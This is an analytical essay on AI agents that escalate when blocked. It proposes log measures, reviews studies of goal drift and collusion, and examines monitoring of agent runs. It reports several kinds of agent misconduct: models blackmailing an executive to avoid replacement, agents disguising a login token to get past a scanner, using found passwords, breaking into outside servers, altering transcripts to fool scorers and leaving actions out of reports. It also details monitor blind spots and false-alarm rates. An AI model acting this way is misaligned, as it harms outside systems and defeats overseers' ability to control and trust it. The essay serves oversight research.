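The two groups therefore largely agree about the cause but still disagree about how worrying it is. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so an agent may resist shutdown whatever its goal. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. One critic of the DeepMind analysis argues that this is the danger people have always warned about. A model doesn't need a permanent wish to survive to resist shutdown if it works out in every new session that shutdown would get in its way.

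One of the DeepMind researchers replies that a goal the user supplies is much easier to control, because the user can also set limits and say that the limits take priority. The disagreement is about whether such limits will keep working as models take on longer tasks. As with the locked file, the instructions that worked here described the obstacle in advance.

The resistance in an Anthropic experiment is harder to explain as models carrying out an assigned task. Most of the models tested blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, even without an explicit goal and when their replacement had the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up. Removing the conflict between goals ended resistance in DeepMind's experiment but not in this one, so the DeepMind result does not hold for every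 case of resistance.

### Can goal-directedness be measured?

Some researchers have tried to measure how goal-directed an agent is instead of asking whether it has a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's behaviour by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A random guess gives each move a probability of 0.5, and the natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on wanting cheese scores −0.50 on average:

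0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

The score depends on which goal the observer tests. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that anything that behaves in a fixed way can get the highest score if the supposed goal is to perform its own actions. A retry loop, for example, would get the highest score for the goal of sending requests. A low score can also mean that the observer tested the wrong goal.

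Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A mouse heading for cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An agent that gets past a lock might be trying to fix the bug, pass the test or satisfy the user. Experiments can separate some of these goals, for example by giving the agent a way to pass the test without fixing the bug, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. That is a good reason not to treat a score as a fact about the agent's inner life, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know which of two goals better predicts what the agent will do.

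A weak agent may also fail at a goal it is pursuing as well as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing an agent's result with what it could have achieved:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

For example, suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, and the agent's measuring skills are good enough to reach 17 cm. If it builds a 16 cm tower, halfway between the two, its goal-directedness is 0.5. The researchers estimated these skills from separate, smaller tasks. Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured the blocks less carefully when measuring was only part of a larger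 task.

Everitt and colleagues also measured persistence directly. In one test, a tower of blocks collapsed partway through, and the agent could rebuild it or give up. The models that scored higher for goal-directedness generally tried harder to rebuild, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Persistence is therefore some evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal. But they warn that in another task, where agents could measure a block as often as they liked, weaker models sometimes got stuck producing the same output, which someone who only counted measurements would have mistaken for dedication.

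### When the goal drifts

An agent that keeps working may no longer be pursuing the goal it was given. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund with an assigned goal, such as cutting the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models then received news stories and emails that encouraged a competing goal, such as making more money, but did not instruct them to change goals.

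The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that went to suitable investments, compared with a run without pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. Agents that were supposed to maximise profits had scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when their instructions simply stated the goal. Every model drifted to some degree, though the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) in the hardest setting.

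In another version, the agent first had to make money as a step towards cutting emissions. Once the fund was large enough, the agent was supposed to stop pursuing profit and sell the polluting stocks. Agents that had spent longer making money drifted more. This resembles the rats that kept pressing after 500 pellets, but the agents' weights had not changed. Arike and colleagues found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text, and a longer first phase gives an agent more of its own trades to imitate.

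In *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version of the study, agents that had drifted mostly described a mixture of the two goals when asked. An agent can therefore continue an activity after the reason for it has gone, and its account of its goal may also shift.

Thirty identical retries in a blocked agent's log are weak evidence of a goal, since a few lines of code could produce them. A new workaround is much better evidence that the agent is working towards a result, but it does not show why the agent wants that result. If the agent stops on learning that a colleague has already fixed the bug it was working on, it was probably pursuing the user's task. That is some reassurance about its aims but not its methods, because it might still bypass the next restriction whenever the task requires it. If it carries on, the cause could be a habit, a misunderstanding or a goal of its own, and it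 would take further experiments to find out which.

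## Which signs of escalation could be measured in an agent's log?

An agent's log could show six signs of escalation: how fast the agent acts, how many resources each attempt uses, how varied its actions are, how serious a boundary it reaches, whether it returns to tactics the system has already refused, and how long it takes to stop and report. These measures are a proposal. No known study has scored AI agents with a set of measures drawn from extinction research, though several have used one or two of them. The seriousness of the boundary matters most, because the other five measures can be the same in a dangerous run and in ordinary debugging.

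*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports the closest thing to an extinction experiment on language-model agents. Two agents checked pieces of code and then judged each other's work. An agent was allowed to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but messages were too short to hold one, so following the rule meant rejecting the work. The reward, however, favoured accepting. Once a pair had broken the rule by accepting each other's work twice, Cahyono saved the pair's history and restarted from that point several times, changing one thing each time.

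After a notice that rewards had stopped, pairs of agents still accepted each other's work in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes, depending on the model. When Cahyono also erased both agents' memories, no pair did. A rewarded behaviour can therefore continue after the reward stops, even if the model's weights don't change, because a record of it stays in the agents' memories.

But this experiment could hardly have detected a burst, because two of the three models were already accepting in every episode and so could not accept more often. Each run also continued for only five episodes after the rewards stopped, too few to show whether the behaviour would have faded.

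### Six measures and where they come from

| Measure | Formula | Related extinction finding | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | (calls ÷ minutes after the block) ÷ (calls ÷ minutes before) | Extinction burst | Poorly, because refusals come back faster than results |
| Cost per attempt | (cost ÷ calls after) ÷ (cost ÷ calls before) | Harder presses | Poorly, because an agent has no clear equivalent of force |
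| Variety of actions | −Σ p log₂ p, before and after | More varied behaviour | Fairly well, but good work is varied too |
| Boundary level | Highest level reached, from 0 to 4 | None (aggression is the closest) | Not at all |
| Return to refused tactics | Returns after trying something else ÷ calls after | Resurgence | Partly, because an agent can read why it failed |
| Time to stopping | Calls from the block to the first attempt to stop, with the share of boundary crossings reported | Persistence | Well for timing, but honesty has no counterpart |

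A blocked agent's attempt rate can rise even if the agent tries no harder, because a refusal usually comes back faster than a result. Researchers can correct for this by leaving out the time the agent spends waiting for tools, just as Toler corrected for the time animals had previously spent eating.

Researchers could measure the tokens, money or computing time an agent uses. The number of tokens it reads grows with its history, even if its behavior doesn't change. The number it writes is a better measure of effort, although a long piece of reasoning may be about whether to stop.

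Lambert and colleagues used another measure of effort that might suit agents. They increased the work required for a reward in steps, for example from one roll of a die to four and then seven, and recorded the last requirement each person met. Researchers could similarly increase the work required for each of an agent's attempts. However, Lambert and colleagues did this while the reward was still available, so they did not measure how people reacted to losing it.

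Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its calls over different types of action. In the formula, p is the share of calls that belong to one type. An agent that makes only one type of call scores 0 bits. An even split between two types gives 1 bit, and an even split between four gives 2 bits.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used this formula in *Beyond pass@1* to look for "meltdowns", in which an agent loses its way during a long task. They calculated the entropy of the tools used over five calls and flagged a rise to more than 1.711 bits. Five calls exceed that only if they use at least four different tools, since three tools give at most 1.52 bits.

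The models that crossed this threshold most often were among the best in the study. On the longest tasks, 19% of runs by DeepSeek V3 and 13% of runs by MiniMax M2.5 crossed it, compared with 0% for four weaker models at every task length. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes end in repeated calls to the same tool. But repeated calls would lower the entropy. High entropy may therefore come from a resourceful agent as easily as from a confused one, and the measure misses an agent stuck in a loop.

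A signal that combines two signs can still be unreliable. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, Santana and Vico (2026) gave a small model a command-line tool that always failed. Their signal required at least five attempts and a rise in entropy, which they treat as a sign of growing uncertainty. They ran each of 50 tasks in five versions that relied on this signal, but it appeared in all five versions for only 36 tasks.

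### A scale for boundaries

Extinction research offers no scale for boundaries, but one for agents could have five levels.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses permitted means that suit the task | Sends a proposed repair to the file's owner |
| 1 | Goes further than the task needs without breaking a rule | Uses an administrator's tool when a narrow one would do |
| 2 | Gets around a restriction but leaves it in place | Loads corrected code from outside a locked file |
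| 3 | Disables a control or uses access that nobody gave it | Uses a password it found in an unrelated file |
| 4 | Acts on outside people or systems without permission | Breaks into another company's servers |

An agent reaches a level by trying, even if the attempt fails, which makes the scale strict. Nearly every run in the locked-file experiment would reach level 3, because the agents usually began by trying to change the file's permissions, which many developers would consider a minor step. The order of the levels is also debatable, since an unwanted email to a stranger (level 4) may do less harm than switching off a company's backups (level 3). Researchers should settle such questions before they read any logs, so that the results don't influence the scale.

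*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) shows that scoring severity is difficult but possible. The researchers exposed agents to ordinary errors, such as missing files and unreachable web pages, and had an AI model rate any unsafe behaviour as low, medium or high severity. When human experts independently checked the model's ratings, the researchers had to rewrite their severity guidance completely. With the new guidance, the experts and the model agreed on the type of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on its severity in 89.2%.

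Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included behaviour rated medium or high. This rate can't be compared with the circumvention rates in other studies, because it covers everything from searching a website too widely to using administrator powers to read a protected file.

The proposed scale rates an agent's actions, regardless of their consequences. In an early trial by Jha and colleagues, an agent running GPT-5.2 could not find a text file on a researcher's website, so it collected every text file from the researcher's GitHub pages. One file contained a well-known AI safety test that included requests for help with making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and university administrators and campus security eventually became involved. Despite these consequences, the agent's actions would probably score only 1.

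A single number also doesn't show which kind of boundary an agent crossed. In the tool-choice experiment by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B used a powerful tool too early in 72.7% of scenarios where doing so meant taking on more authority, but in only 28.3% of scenarios where it meant affecting more people or systems than necessary. A log should therefore record the kind of boundary as well as its level.

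### Going back and giving up

A return to a refused tactic resembles resurgence if the agent has tried something else in the meantime. For example, after the system rejects its edit, an agent may try a workaround, see it fail, and send the original edit again. Sending the same edit twice in a row is a retry. An agent can sensibly return to a tactic if the first failure was temporary, so researchers should count only returns after a refusal that the agent had reason to think was permanent.

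Time to stopping is hard to calculate because many runs end before the agent gives up. Without any intervention, the model that Santana and Vico tested made about 33 attempts per task with the broken tool and gave up in only 8% of runs, so the average of 33 mostly reflects how long the runs lasted. Survival analysis, a method from medical research, accounts for the remaining runs by recording that the agent had not yet stopped when they ended. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applied it to 84,540 trajectories, but measured how long agents could wait, not how long they kept trying.

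The scaffold can also control when an agent stops. Jha and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 4.8 found that something was blocking its network access, stopped and recorded the problem. A setting that keeps the agent working towards its goal then made it continue, and it bypassed the block. The log should therefore record when an agent first tries to stop. Khanal and colleagues' scaffold ended a run if the agent made the same call three times within six steps. This saves money but cuts short the loops that a measure of persistence should count.

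A yes-or-no score for honesty also loses information. In its final answer, the Opus agent mentioned the bypass but not the instructions it had saved for future agents on how to repeat it. Recording the share of boundary crossings that the agent reported is more informative. Across the whole study, final reports mentioned 51% of the behaviours rated medium or high. Some of the unreported behaviours were only plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they had carried out successfully.

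### The same figures from two different runs

Suppose an agent makes 10 calls in five minutes, of which 8 are edits and 2 are reads. The system then refuses to let it change a locked file. Over the next three minutes it makes 18 calls: 6 reads, 6 commands, 3 searches and 3 edits. Its rate has gone from 2 calls a minute to 6, so the ratio is 3. Its entropy before the block is

−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72 bits

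and afterwards it is

−(2 × ⅓ log₂ ⅓ + 2 × ⅙ log₂ ⅙) = 1.92 bits

The agent also writes 300 tokens per call before the block and 450 after it, a cost ratio of 1.5.

During those three minutes, the agent searches the machine for passwords, reads six configuration files and finds an administrator's password in one of them. It runs six commands with that password to try to unlock the file. Between these steps it tries the refused edit three more times. Nothing works, so it stops and reports everything it did, including its use of the password.

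A second agent has the same figures before an automatic check rejects its edit because a test fails. It then searches the code three times to see where a function is used, reads six files, runs the tests six times and resubmits the edit three times. The check still rejects the edit, so this agent also stops and gives a full account.

| Measure | Locked file | Failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 3 times as high | 3 times as high |
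| Cost per attempt | 1.5 times as high | 1.5 times as high |
| Variety | 0.72 to 1.92 bits | 0.72 to 1.92 bits |
| Return to refused tactics | 3 of 18 calls | 3 of 18 calls |
| Time to stopping | 18 calls, full report | 18 calls, full report |
| Highest boundary level | 3 | 0 |

Only the boundary level differs between the two runs, and it is the one measure that counting calls cannot provide. A person or another model has to check the commands against the passwords the agent was allowed to use.

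Even the tripled rate depends on whether time spent waiting for tools is counted. Suppose the first agent spent three of the five minutes before the block waiting for tools, but only 36 seconds of the three minutes after it. The agent was then active for 2 minutes before the block and 2.4 minutes after it, so its rate rose from 5 calls per active minute to 7.5, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 3.

Moreover, extinction researchers usually count only the action that is no longer rewarded. By that definition there was no burst, because the blocked action was editing and the agent's edits fell from 1.6 to 1 a minute, though it did more of everything else.

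The entropy depends on how the analyst sorts the calls. If searches count as reads, the entropy after the block is 1.46 bits instead of 1.92. If the agent does everything through a single command-line tool and the analyst sorts calls by tool, the entropy is 0 throughout. The number of calls also affects the entropy, because rare actions are more likely to appear among 18 calls than among 10. A fair comparison would use the same number of calls before and after the block.

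### Choosing a baseline

The rate before the block can also be measured in more than one way. Suppose the first agent made 4 of its 10 calls in the first minute, 3 in the second and 1 in each of the last three. After the block it makes 6 calls every minute. Suppose also that researchers run an identical copy without the block, and that this copy speeds up to 5 calls a minute because it has finished editing and started testing.

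| Baseline | Calls per minute | Rate after the block, relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Last minute before the block | 1 | 6 |
| Average of the five minutes before | 2 | 3 |
| Busiest minute before | 4 | 1.5 |
| Unblocked copy at the same stage | 5 | 1.2 |

The same log therefore shows a sixfold increase or almost none, depending on the baseline. Using the busiest minute as the baseline is similar to the strict rule that Lerman and Iwata used for bursts. But only a comparison with the unblocked copy measures what the block changed, because that copy includes whatever the agent would have done anyway. Researchers also need to decide in advance how long after the block to measure, since Katz sometimes found a burst only in the first minute.

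A rise in the variety of an agent's actions is also hard to interpret without the right baseline. Alessandri and Lattal discuss an experiment by Notterman in which the force of a response and its variability both rose sharply once rewards stopped. Both were moving back towards their levels before training, so the rise may have been a return to earlier behaviour rather than a reaction to the loss. The same may happen with agents, many of which begin a task by exploring and then settle into editing. If the baseline covers only the editing, a blocked agent that starts exploring again will seem unusually erratic, even though it is only doing what it did at the beginning.

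Comparisons between people or agents also have to account for how each one usually behaves. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* divided each session's rate of destructive behaviour by the person's average over the last five baseline sessions. Jha and colleagues did much the same for agents, dividing the number of steps in each run by the same agent's average on the same task when there was no error. On this measure, errors made runs two to three times as long.

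Boundary crossings are better compared by subtraction than by division, because most agents have none before a block and a ratio would require dividing by zero. If 2% of unblocked runs and 18% of blocked runs reach level 2 or higher, the block added 16 percentage points.

### The runs a valid test needs

A valid test needs an unblocked run for comparison, identical to the blocked run until the moment of the block. Cahyono's method of restarting a saved history provides one. Both runs then share the same progress and mistakes, so any later difference comes from the block or from chance. Researchers would need several restarts with the block and several without it, because a model can act differently each time from the same starting point.

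An agent's response to a block could depend heavily on what happened just before it. Lambert and colleagues describe their earlier experiment with 69 adults, in which those who had received only one reward shortly before extinction were more likely to persist than those who had already had almost as much as they wanted.

The twin should also receive replies as short and quick as a refusal, such as "file saved" in place of "permission denied". Otherwise the blocked agent may act faster only because it has less to read. Any other messages need the same wording in both runs. In one version of their experiment, Santana and Vico told the struggling model, in the first person, that the fault was not its own and that it could stop if it wanted. The model gave up in 36% of runs with this message, 14% with an impersonal version, and 8% with a technical notice.

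Researchers must also know what agents do by default. Cahyono tried two simulated markets and abandoned them because new agents there had no tendency to compete. If the agents later kept prices high together, nobody could tell whether they were persisting in a learned behaviour or following their default.

Another possibility is that agents only copy the pattern in their own history. To check this, Cahyono took histories of mostly rejections and changed the rule so that a summary was enough for acceptance. In 88 of 90 cases the agent's first verdict was to accept, so it had not simply copied its past. However, the reward also favoured acceptance, which made the change easy.

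The test then needs two kinds of block. In the first, the usual route closes but another permitted route stays open. In the second, no permitted route is left, and the agent should stop and report. An agent that crosses boundaries only in the second case is doing so as a last resort. If it also crosses them in the first, it either prefers the forbidden route or isn't looking for permitted ones.

The permitted route must work, or the agent will look reckless for avoiding a route that would have failed. Yang and colleagues had two AI models judge whether each tool could complete its task, and human experts then reviewed the scenarios that passed. The study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues is a good model for the case without a permitted route, because the same shortcut is available whether the official route is open or blocked.

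Finally, every version should give the agent the same number of opportunities to cross a boundary, for example 20 calls with the same shortcut available. If an unblocked agent finishes after five calls, it should receive similar tasks until it has made 20. Without this rule, blocked agents would reach higher levels partly because their runs are longer.

When researchers cannot hold the number of opportunities constant, they can calculate a rate per step. Jha and colleagues counted 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in runs with errors and 0.41 in runs without, a ratio of about 160. A two- to threefold difference in run length cannot explain a gap that large. However, the error-free figure comes only from successful runs, which may exaggerate the gap somewhat.

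### Evidence that would count against each measure

The attempt rate would be useless as a sign of escalation if a matched agent that wasn't blocked sped up just as much when it received equally quick replies. The resources used per attempt would also be useless if they rose by the same amount whenever the matched agent reached a difficult step that wasn't blocked, because they would then measure how hard the work is.

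To be a useful sign of escalation, variety should rise more in runs that later cross a boundary than in runs that find a permitted way forward. The results from Khanal and colleagues give some reason to expect that it won't. Their agents did ordinary tasks and faced no deliberate block, so the question remains open. But a measure that flags the most capable models most often will probably produce many false alarms.

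If the agent and its twin reach the same boundary levels when given the same number of opportunities, the behaviour isn't escalation. The scale would be unreliable if people who scored the same logs independently often disagreed.

An agent that returns to a refused tactic might only have lost its record of the refusal, since scaffolds often shorten a long history to save space. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono found that collusion lasted only while the rewarded episodes remained in the agents' memory. To test for forgetting, researchers could put the refusal back into the history and restart the run. If the agent no longer returns to the tactic, the measure was detecting forgetting rather than persistence.

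Time to stopping would be a poor measure of the agent if it changed mainly with the scaffold's step limit or automatic messages. It would also be a poor sign of danger if agents that stopped late were no more likely to cross a boundary at each opportunity than those that stopped early. Jha and colleagues found that runs with unsafe behaviour were significantly longer than other runs with errors, but longer runs also contain more opportunities to cross a boundary, so this finding doesn't show whether the risk at each opportunity was higher.

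A further test is whether the rate, cost or variety tends to rise several calls before an agent crosses a serious boundary. If so, that measure could serve as a warning. If agents usually go from level 0 to level 3 in a single call with no earlier change, these measures can only describe the run afterwards.

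## Can monitors catch escalation in time?

A monitor can prevent harm only if it detects a warning sign early enough and someone then stops the agent. In 2026, OpenAI had early warnings but failed to stop its agents from breaking into Hugging Face. Before the break-in, staff investigated two alerts about agents misusing an internal service, but they let the tests continue after the first alert and restarted them after the second.

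### Why checking single actions is not enough

Many safety systems check an agent's actions one at a time. They block forbidden actions, ask the user about sensitive ones and allow the rest. OpenAI describes how its long-running model, the one that escaped its sandbox to post on GitHub, got around such a check. The model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions. A scanner recognised a login token in the model's request and blocked the request. The model then disguised the token and wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

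A check of the disguised request alone would have found little to flag, but someone reading the whole run would have seen a refusal followed by a new version of the same request. Most proposed measures of escalation also need the whole run, because they compare an agent's behaviour before and after a block.

Checks on single actions are still useful when an action is plainly dangerous. Codex has an "auto-review" mode in which a second model examines any tool call that needs extra permissions and can block it or ask the user before it runs. OpenAI tested auto-review on some of the runs from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

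### What a trajectory monitor does

A trajectory monitor reads an agent's whole run as it develops. OpenAI built one for its long-running model after pausing internal use of the model. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

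The user is a convenient reviewer because they know what they asked for. But they also want the task finished, and they may not know about rules that protect other people's systems.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use and sends more serious cases to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and had produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Agents had disguised commands to avoid monitoring, used other copies of the model to get past restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming.

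The lack of alerts at the highest level could mean that nothing serious happened or that the monitor missed something serious. The monitor flagged every problem that employees reported independently, but this is a modest test because employees can report only what they notice.

The coverage figure also applies only to coding. OpenAI says its monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research workloads, which include tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face incident. A company can therefore monitor nearly all of one kind of work and still miss its most dangerous agents.

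Two outside researchers, Rein and Kaufman, later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), they report finding several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

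Some monitors read a run only after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates this monitoring from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and automatic filters. A late alert may be enough if the agent deleted a file that has a backup, but it is much less useful if the agent published a password.

### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new safeguards for its long-running model by rerunning the model in recreations of a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low severity.

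OpenAI gives no figures for this test. It notes that the model did not always misbehave in the same way the second time, partly because the recreated environments were imperfect. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test cannot show how well the safeguards would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

Two of the three misses that OpenAI describes began with an obstacle. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared. It started exploring other machines that belonged to the same user, and tried unsuccessfully to enter machines belonging to other employees, without a good reason. In another, all of the model's commands were hanging, so it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill. That command also hung, and never ran. (In the third, the model started a second coding agent with the usual approval checks switched off,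 although it did not need to.)

"Low severity" seems to refer mainly to the results. The five-level scale proposed earlier rates what an agent attempts, so trying to enter a colleague's machine without permission would score 3 even if it failed. A monitor that ignores such failed attempts may miss the clearest warning that the next one could succeed.

OpenAI restored limited access to the model and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. The same day, its security staff were linking a different group of agents to the break-in at Hugging Face.

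### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The technical report on the incident by OpenAI shows what staff knew at each stage.

| Date | What prompted the investigation | What responders concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning of the internal network | Agents taking ExploitGym were using the package service as a message board and a route into the network | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
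| 4–5 July | The package service failed after heavy use by agents | Someone had gained administrator-level control of the service | Took it offline, rebuilt it and closed the known weaknesses |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests linked to the service | The activity came from ExploitGym, with no known link to Hugging Face | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

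Detection worked at the first alert. Responders traced the scanning to the right test and discovered the message board two weeks before the breach. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue. Perhaps scanning a network looked normal for agents whose task was to attack software. By the time staff let the test continue, agents had already had administrator access to the package service for several hours.

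An even earlier sign came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.

In early July, responders found an unauthorised account and software that let agents run their own commands on the service. They treated this mainly as a security fault and repaired it, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The June responders had already found the message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or understand why it mattered. The repair closed one route but did not change the agents' tendency to look for others.

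OpenAI reports no alert during the break-in itself, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI, as a customer, asked the next day whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI linked the attack to the agents on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among their files.

The response on 19 July was also too slow to prevent further damage. The alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents stole access tokens, and they then read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37.

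### Would the new monitor have been early enough?

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. The system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

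OpenAI estimates that this system would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible because more than two days passed between the first messages on the July message board and the first theft of data from Hugging Face, and agents wrote openly about what they were doing.

But OpenAI made this estimate already knowing which agents had misbehaved and how, and it says that hindsight improved its ability to find such behaviour. It does not report how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same period. The estimate also covers only when staff would have received a page, not when they would have stopped the agents. In June, staff received an alert and understood much of what it meant, but the test continued.

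The new rule for pausing may therefore matter as much as the new monitor. In June, the rule would have required staff to show that the alert was false, but the alert was correct. If the first alert on 19 July had triggered a page, staff would have had to pause the test by about 12:35, two hours before the agents stole the tokens.

Even when a monitor flags a run quickly, stopping the run can take much longer. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another two and a half hours to end the run.

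The acceptable monitoring delay depends on how quickly an agent escalates. The long-running model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox, so an alert after 15 minutes could have left time to intervene. The agents in the Hugging Face attack took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. But an agent that picks an administrator's tool after one failed call crosses the boundary in a single step, which only a check before the action can prevent.

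### Why most alerts may be false

Even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms if escalation is rare. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 escalates, and that a monitor catches 90% of those sessions but also flags 0.5% of the others. The share of its alerts that are correct is

(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.005) = 1.8%

In a million sessions, 100 escalate and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Reviewers read about 57 alerts for each real case, and may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

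The table shows how several changes would affect the result, again for a million sessions.

| Change | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| The monitor catches every escalation | 100 | 5,000 | 2.0% |
| The monitor raises a tenth as many false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| A second reviewer upholds 90% of correct alerts and 5% of false ones | 81 | 250 | 24% |
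| The monitor covers only sessions in which 1 in 1,000 escalates | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |

Reducing false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are correct, while catching the last 10% of escalations hardly changes it. A second review reduces false alarms but misses nine more real cases.

Severity tiers help by reserving the fastest response for the worst cases. Suppose 10 of the 100 escalations involve an attack on an outside system, and a narrow rule catches 8 of them with 10 false alarms. Staff would then receive 18 urgent pages, 44% of them correct, and could review the remaining alerts during working hours. But this works only if the monitor ranks severity correctly early on. The network scan in June, for example, might have seemed minor compared with what followed.

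The figures for a second review also depend on the second reviewer not repeating the first one's mistakes. If the second reviewer upheld half of the false alerts instead of 5%, only about 3% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

METR encountered a related problem when it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face incident. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code and described it as something harmless. The first copy's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the change. Two reviews by the same model may therefore be little better than one. OpenAI says it checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models, which should help if those models make different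 mistakes.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a two-stage review of about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection, and the company wanted to find similar cases. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

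A single scan with a 0.5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 2.4 million false alerts in a collection of that size, far too many for people to read. But the first scan limits what the second can find. An earlier search had covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group of runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident happened in one of those runs in January 2026 and went unnoticed until August.

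Alerts could also be more reliable if the monitor took into account whether an agent had just been blocked. The agents that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested took far more shortcuts when the official route was closed. If sessions with a block escalate ten times as often as the average session, about 15% of the same monitor's alerts on those sessions would be correct (last row of the table). A monitor can easily detect a denied permission, but an impossible task is harder to recognise.

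### When the record is incomplete or altered

All of these systems depend on an accurate record. METR found that agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident, so some recorded results differed from the real ones. The changes it found were small, obvious tests. The agents said they aimed to deceive the automatic scorer, and METR saw no sign that they wanted to deceive people. It could not rule out subtler changes.

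OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and scorers ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR worked from transcripts OpenAI supplied. OpenAI and METR may be referring to different records, but neither explains the difference. METR notes that the agents' preparations remained visible in the transcripts, so a monitor reading the whole run could have noticed them before it reached a false result.

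Records can also be incomplete without tampering. Most of METR's transcripts were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted. Rein argues that developers should treat an agent's transcript as untrusted and protect the systems that record and display it as carefully as other critical security systems.

An agent's chain of thought can reveal its intentions before it acts, but the chain of thought may be incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls chain-of-thought monitoring promising but imperfect, and warns that it may be fragile.

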